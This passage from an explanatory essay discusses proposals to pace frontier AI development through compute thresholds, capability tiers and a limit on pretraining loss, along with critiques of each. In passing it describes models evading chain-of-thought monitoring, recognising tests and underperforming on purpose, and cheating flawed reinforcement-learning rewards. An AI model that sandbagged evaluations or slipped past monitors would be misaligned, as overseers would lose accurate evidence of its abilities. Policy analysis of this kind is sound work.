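In its filing for a public share offering, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argued on 6 November that the company appeared to have crossed it already. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on the progress it expected from future models and its overall pace, not on anything it had observed in current models.

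The policy's wording allows this, since progress that Anthropic expects counts as much as progress it observes. That makes the rule more useful as a warning, because a company that waited for several model generations of clear evidence might find that research had already accelerated much further. But because the finding rests on a forecast, no benchmark result is enough to establish or refute it. Much of the evidence for it is also private.

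Anthropic's July revision had also narrowed the threshold. The company would not treat it as crossed if the overall pace of progress were constant or slowing, even if AI tools made progress far faster than it would otherwise have been. A company could therefore automate much of its research without crossing the threshold, as long as a slowdown from other causes offset the help from AI.

### The European Union's presumption

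The EU's AI Act uses training compute as its first filter. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, or risks of large-scale harm.

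The Act allows the presumption to be corrected in either direction. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose such risks, and the Commission can designate a model below it after considering other criteria, including benchmark results and the number of users.

After that, the rules depend on what models can do. The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter define risk tiers by capability and test their models against them. They must cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They also run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development. As in the companies' first policies, compute can determine when a model is tested and capabilities determine its risk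 tier, but the code lets each company choose its own compute multiple.

### Frontier models under 10^26 operations

Compute thresholds work only if the most capable models also use the most compute. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心 points out that two American laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 10^26 as their threshold. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold in any single run, because better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger runs. He expects compute to remain important, but much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

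backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosed totals include reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving out post-training. But Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, points out that "most" does not rule out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more. backslashN is more concerned about proposed international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters, since developers may soon be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor.

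Anthropic has favoured a lower training compute threshold since June 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wants regulators to set the threshold for large developers at 10^25 operations. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. He also wants rules to take account of what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

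David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a limit of 10^25 operations could burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed limit. That figure may be right for the largest models but would greatly overstate the compute used for most of the Claude models released in 2026. Applying the rule only to large developers, as McCandlish suggests, would answer part of Sacks's objection.

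A lower compute threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today will need fewer than 10^25 in about two years. At the 16-fold annual rate in MIRI's analysis, that would take ten months.

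## Should a loss figure set limits on AI development?

Unlike a compute threshold, a threshold on loss would not weaken as training methods improve, because better methods lower the loss too. Pachocki proposed one in the November 2026 essay that accompanied OpenAI's loss curve. Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes him saying more bluntly in a later interview, "We must establish a stopping point."

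### From compression to a stopping point

Pachocki argues in an essay that the many techniques AI companies use mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to compress text. In the essay's central passage, which David Manheim quotes in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki says that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, so a measure based on perplexity could be a shared benchmark for general intelligence. He says the measure would work the same way no matter how much of the research AI systems were doing.

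The proposal relies on a forecast extrapolated from earlier models. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and according to The Rupture Brief, models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them today. One possibility is a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks this could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

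There may be little time to prepare. At the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimated for the period since February 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. At the earlier rate, the same fall would take almost three years.

The forecast of new abilities is weaker than the forecast of the loss. It relies on one company's models, and people matched the abilities to the losses only after seeing both. The models that solved open problems also had far more reinforcement learning than GPT-3.5, so the loss of 0.76 was not the only difference.

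Pachocki's better argument for using loss concerns monitoring. He expects that as loss falls, today's main methods of checking models' alignment will get worse and models will more often recognise that they are being tested or trained. Models with lower loss can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a monitor to read. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. For that milestone, loss is more than a rough proxy for danger, because it tracks the ability that makes the existing monitors fail.

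He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them. They would share standards for what to disclose and for how to challenge each other's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe.

### Difficulties that Pachocki concedes

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, the AI Futures Project's response (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself names. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they are detached from actionable evaluations, they leave out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach.

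A loss limit is hard to act on because it is not tied to evaluations of specific dangers. If a model reaches a loss of 0.70, its developer knows that it predicts code better than its predecessors but not whether to prepare for cyberattacks, biological weapons or something else. The limit is also hard to choose because the lowest achievable loss is unknown. A loss of 0.70 might be close to it, leaving little progress to prevent, or models might still be able to improve a great deal.

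Larsen and colleagues are not very concerned about either problem, because both affect when to slow down and they think that time has already come. In their view, developers can't yet control or secure their models well enough, and society is not ready for AI that improves itself. That answer will satisfy people who already want a slowdown, but a government that would restrict development only in response to a specific danger still needs evidence linking the loss to that danger.

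### Can companies use the same scale?

Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so its models have a lower loss per token. Manheim points out that a naive comparison would therefore make Anthropic look much closer to any fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 0.70 nats per token and a company's tokenizer produces 30 percent more tokens than OpenAI's on the same text. The company would have to stop at the equivalent of 0.91 on OpenAI's scale, which is roughly the loss of GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

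Differences in the text used to measure loss cause an even larger mismatch, because each company uses its own code. Every model on Anthropic's published curve, starting with Claude 1 in 2023, is already far below 0.68, so applying Pachocki's window to those figures would have ruled out all of them.

Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard. They are right that the adjustment is easy, since measuring loss in bits per byte removes most of the problem. Manheim still objects that a company negotiating a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

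Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one dataset for testing every company. Shared tests often leak into training data, but a limit would give companies a reason to prevent this, because a leak would lower a company's loss and bring it closer to the limit. Choosing the text would be harder than they suggest, however. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison between models. Each company would therefore have grounds to argue for the text on which its own models had the higher loss.

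A first agreement might not need a common scale for loss. Mowshowitz accepts that the figures may not be comparable at first, because the relative path of loss within one family of models matters most. Each company could then promise to keep its models' loss above a stated point on its own curve. Someone would still have to decide which points on the different curves were equally strict, perhaps by measuring the loss of the same open-weight models on each company's text.

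### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan responded for Anthropic on 4 December. He called Pachocki's essay a valuable contribution and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing, the deliberate slowing of development. He also shared Pachocki's concern that AI could begin to improve itself without human oversight. He granted that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Such a forecast is useful in a limit because a developer could stop before reinforcement learning turned the base model into a capable agent.

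He nevertheless sees three drawbacks, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes. One is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower on Anthropic's capability index, so a limit of 0.89, for instance, would have allowed OpenAI to train o3 but not the less capable GPT-4.5. Another is that companies could easily manipulate the figure.

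Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining could make development more dangerous. Companies that couldn't improve their base models would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Reinforcement learning trains a model in environments, which are tasks with an automatic reward. A flawed reward can reinforce cheating or other unwanted behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

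How much this matters depends on how far reinforcement learning can improve today's base models. If the gains soon stop, companies benefit little from switching to it, and the limit slows them down. If it can go much further, the limit slows progress less and redirects it more. Ivanov's work on open-weight models suggests that a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result applies to the leading companies at all. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter systems despite the limit.

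Kaplan warned that a limit on loss would lead to dangerous extra reinforcement learning, but companies are already expanding reinforcement learning without such a limit. His warning also applies mainly to a limit on loss alone. Pachocki wrote "perplexity and other measurements", so a limit that also covered finished models would fit his proposal.

Almost two years earlier, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) raised a similar concern about laws that assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI. It cited growing evidence that pretraining might be reaching its limits while companies turned to reasoning at the time of use. Any slowdown was temporary, since OpenAI's loss has fallen faster in 2026 than in the years before. But companies also kept the new methods, so rules that cover only pretraining miss even more than they did then.

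### Four measures instead of one

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring overall ability would capture the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Measuring evasion would test whether lower loss is weakening chain-of-thought monitoring, as Pachocki expects.

The choice of how to measure research speed reflects a deeper disagreement about whether it matters who did the research. Pachocki sees an advantage in loss meaning the same thing whether people or machines did the work. Kaplan worries mainly about AI that improves itself without oversight, so for his purpose the difference matters a great deal. The Rupture Brief notes that perplexity does not measure how much of the work people still direct. Pachocki himself thinks models help researchers turn ideas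 into results but do not yet drive a research programme. Lorica thinks AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

A rule that uses several measures has to specify how to combine them. Suppose each of the four would miss a dangerous model 30 percent of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 10 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. If one measure over its limit is enough to stop development, the rule misses fewer than 1 percent of dangerous models but stops 34 percent of harmless ones. If all four have to be over their limits, it almost never stops a harmless model but misses 76 percent of dangerous ones. A company would have to game all four measures to escape the first, stricter rule, but only the easiest one to escape the second. Real errors would not be independent, since a company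 that hides one ability may hide others, so even the stricter rule would miss more dangerous models than this calculation suggests.

### When the measure becomes a target

A measure often becomes unreliable once people have a reason to change it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. Task scores have had this problem for years because developers want high scores, test questions leak into training data, and models learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. Lorica says loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

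That record may not hold if loss is used to set a limit. Until now, developers have wanted low loss because it gave them better models, and nobody gained anything by reporting a high one. A limit would give them a reason to report a higher loss, which they can do without reducing a model's abilities. Kaplan thinks a company could do this with almost no effort. Manheim agrees that such sabotage would be trivial but still thinks the loss of a base model is harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Larsen and colleagues compare a loss limit only with a promise to write a convincing safety case, and they consider the limit less open to gaming because it at least involves a definite number.

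The same reversal would occur with task scores. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can put little effort into elicitation, and a model that recognises a test may underperform. So whichever measure regulators choose, evidence that a model has crossed the limit will be more trustworthy than evidence that it hasn't. A model can't easily predict unfamiliar text well or solve new, difficult problems by accident, but it might seem less capable than it is for many reasons.

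Loss figures and task scores need different kinds of checking. An auditor can recompute a loss quickly, but needs deep access to the company to find out whether the company gamed the figure. Larsen and colleagues suggest that technical auditors read the training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that the company has hidden. Auditors may still disagree about what counts as gaming, because some legitimate changes in training also affect the loss. Checking a task score takes less access to the company's training methods but much more expert time, and it covers only the tasks in the test.

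Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a company had complied. The Rupture Brief notes the same omission in a later essay by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman. In reply, Kaplan does mention independent testers and evaluators embedded in the companies, and suggests that regulatory scrutiny might discourage gaming. Larsen and colleagues expect that people would notice the worst abuses and that developers could then amend the standard. That seems reasonable for a standard that companies revise every few months, but amending a limit written into law would take longer.

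Andrew O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, would drop loss altogether. He agrees that further training should depend on demonstrated control, but would test for control by checking in isolated environments whether agents complete tasks, stay within their access rights and behave safely. These tests measure more directly what people fear. However, developers can run them only once the model exists, whereas they can track loss during pretraining and stop partway.

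### Progress that builds up behind a limit

A better measure would answer many of these objections, but it would not help with the problem that most concerns Larsen and colleagues. If companies can't train stronger models but can still do research, they accumulate improvements that they aren't allowed to use, which researchers call an overhang. When the limit ends, or when a company breaks it, those improvements can all appear in a single model.

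Suppose a company normally gains 16 points a year on a capability index, half of them from pretraining. A limit lasts for one year, during which research continues at full speed. After it ends, the company needs four more months to train a model that uses everything it has learned.

| | No limit | Limit on loss only | Limit on overall ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain after 12 months | 16 points | 8 points | 0 points |
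| Gain after 16 months | 21 points | 21 points | 21 points |
| Gain in the last four months | 5 points | 13 points | 21 points |
| Speed in the last four months, compared with normal | 1 time | 2.5 times | 4 times |

The company can keep improving its models through post-training under the limit on loss, so this limit leaves a smaller backlog but also slows progress less while it lasts. Larsen and colleagues make this point about Pachocki's proposal. The table probably exaggerates both backlogs, since researchers need large training runs to find out which of their ideas work at scale.

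A sudden catch-up would be especially dangerous if safety researchers needed to study each generation of models before the next one arrived. But Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful overall only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time prevents. Developers might also keep the limit in place or lift it gradually. Pachocki hopes for a series of successive limits, which would spread the catch-up over several stages.

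Theft is harder to plan for, because a company or country outside the agreement that obtained the unused methods could apply them at once. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, expects that China would steal the accumulated methods and that this would probably end the slowdown suddenly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms. They would accept it even without that restriction if a reasonable third party enforced it, but they rank it below other ways of slowing AI down.

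### Limits on research instead of models

Stein-Perlman objects both to loss as a measure of capability and to the idea of slowing AI by banning models that are too capable. On this view, a slowdown has to restrict AI research itself, because otherwise the knowledge needed to build the banned models keeps growing. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute, followed by deployment lags (waiting periods before companies put new models to use).

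A cap on a company's total research compute would differ from the thresholds in existing laws, which count the operations used to train one model. It would also slow the experiments that lead to better algorithms. But companies would still improve their methods within the cap, and loss would reflect those improvements. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, suggests for this reason that loss may be a better basis for pacing than compute alone, while doubting that it is exactly the right metric. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, calls perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes, a view compatible with using it alongside a compute cap.

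The alternatives also produce overhangs. If a rule moved compute away from capabilities research, companies could move it back when the rule ended. During a deployment lag, companies would accumulate finished models they weren't yet using.

Kaplan and Stein-Perlman agree most closely about waiting periods. Kaplan wants to combine his four measures with a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Under this proposal, after a company finishes training a new model, it would wait for some time before using internal models that push the frontier forward to develop stronger AI. The wait would directly slow the process by which AI improves AI, and companies could apply the rule without agreeing on a maximum level of ability. They would still need to measure capability to decide which models push the frontier forward, but an error would cause an unnecessary delay or a missed one, which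 is less serious than wrongly lifting a ban.

### Agreeing on a limit and lifting it

Any limit on AI development, whether it uses loss, task scores or compute, depends on competitors acting together, because a company that stayed out could overtake those that complied. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and Altman and Brockman say this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how difficult it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on a method. Altman hopes to build on the White House Accords, under which, he says, companies agreed to establish safety standards and best practices.

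Lifting a limit may be harder than setting one. Pachocki wants the standard to specify concretely what developers must achieve before they go further, but his example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, is not yet a test that developers could pass or fail. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, even if it is safe, or is likely to find out soon. Without such a test, commercial pressure could decide when the limit ends, or the limit might never end. Manheim would instead stop all training until developers had agreed on the rules. Companies would then have no gap to exploit while they negotiated, but they would have to give up the most before they knew what would allow them to start again.
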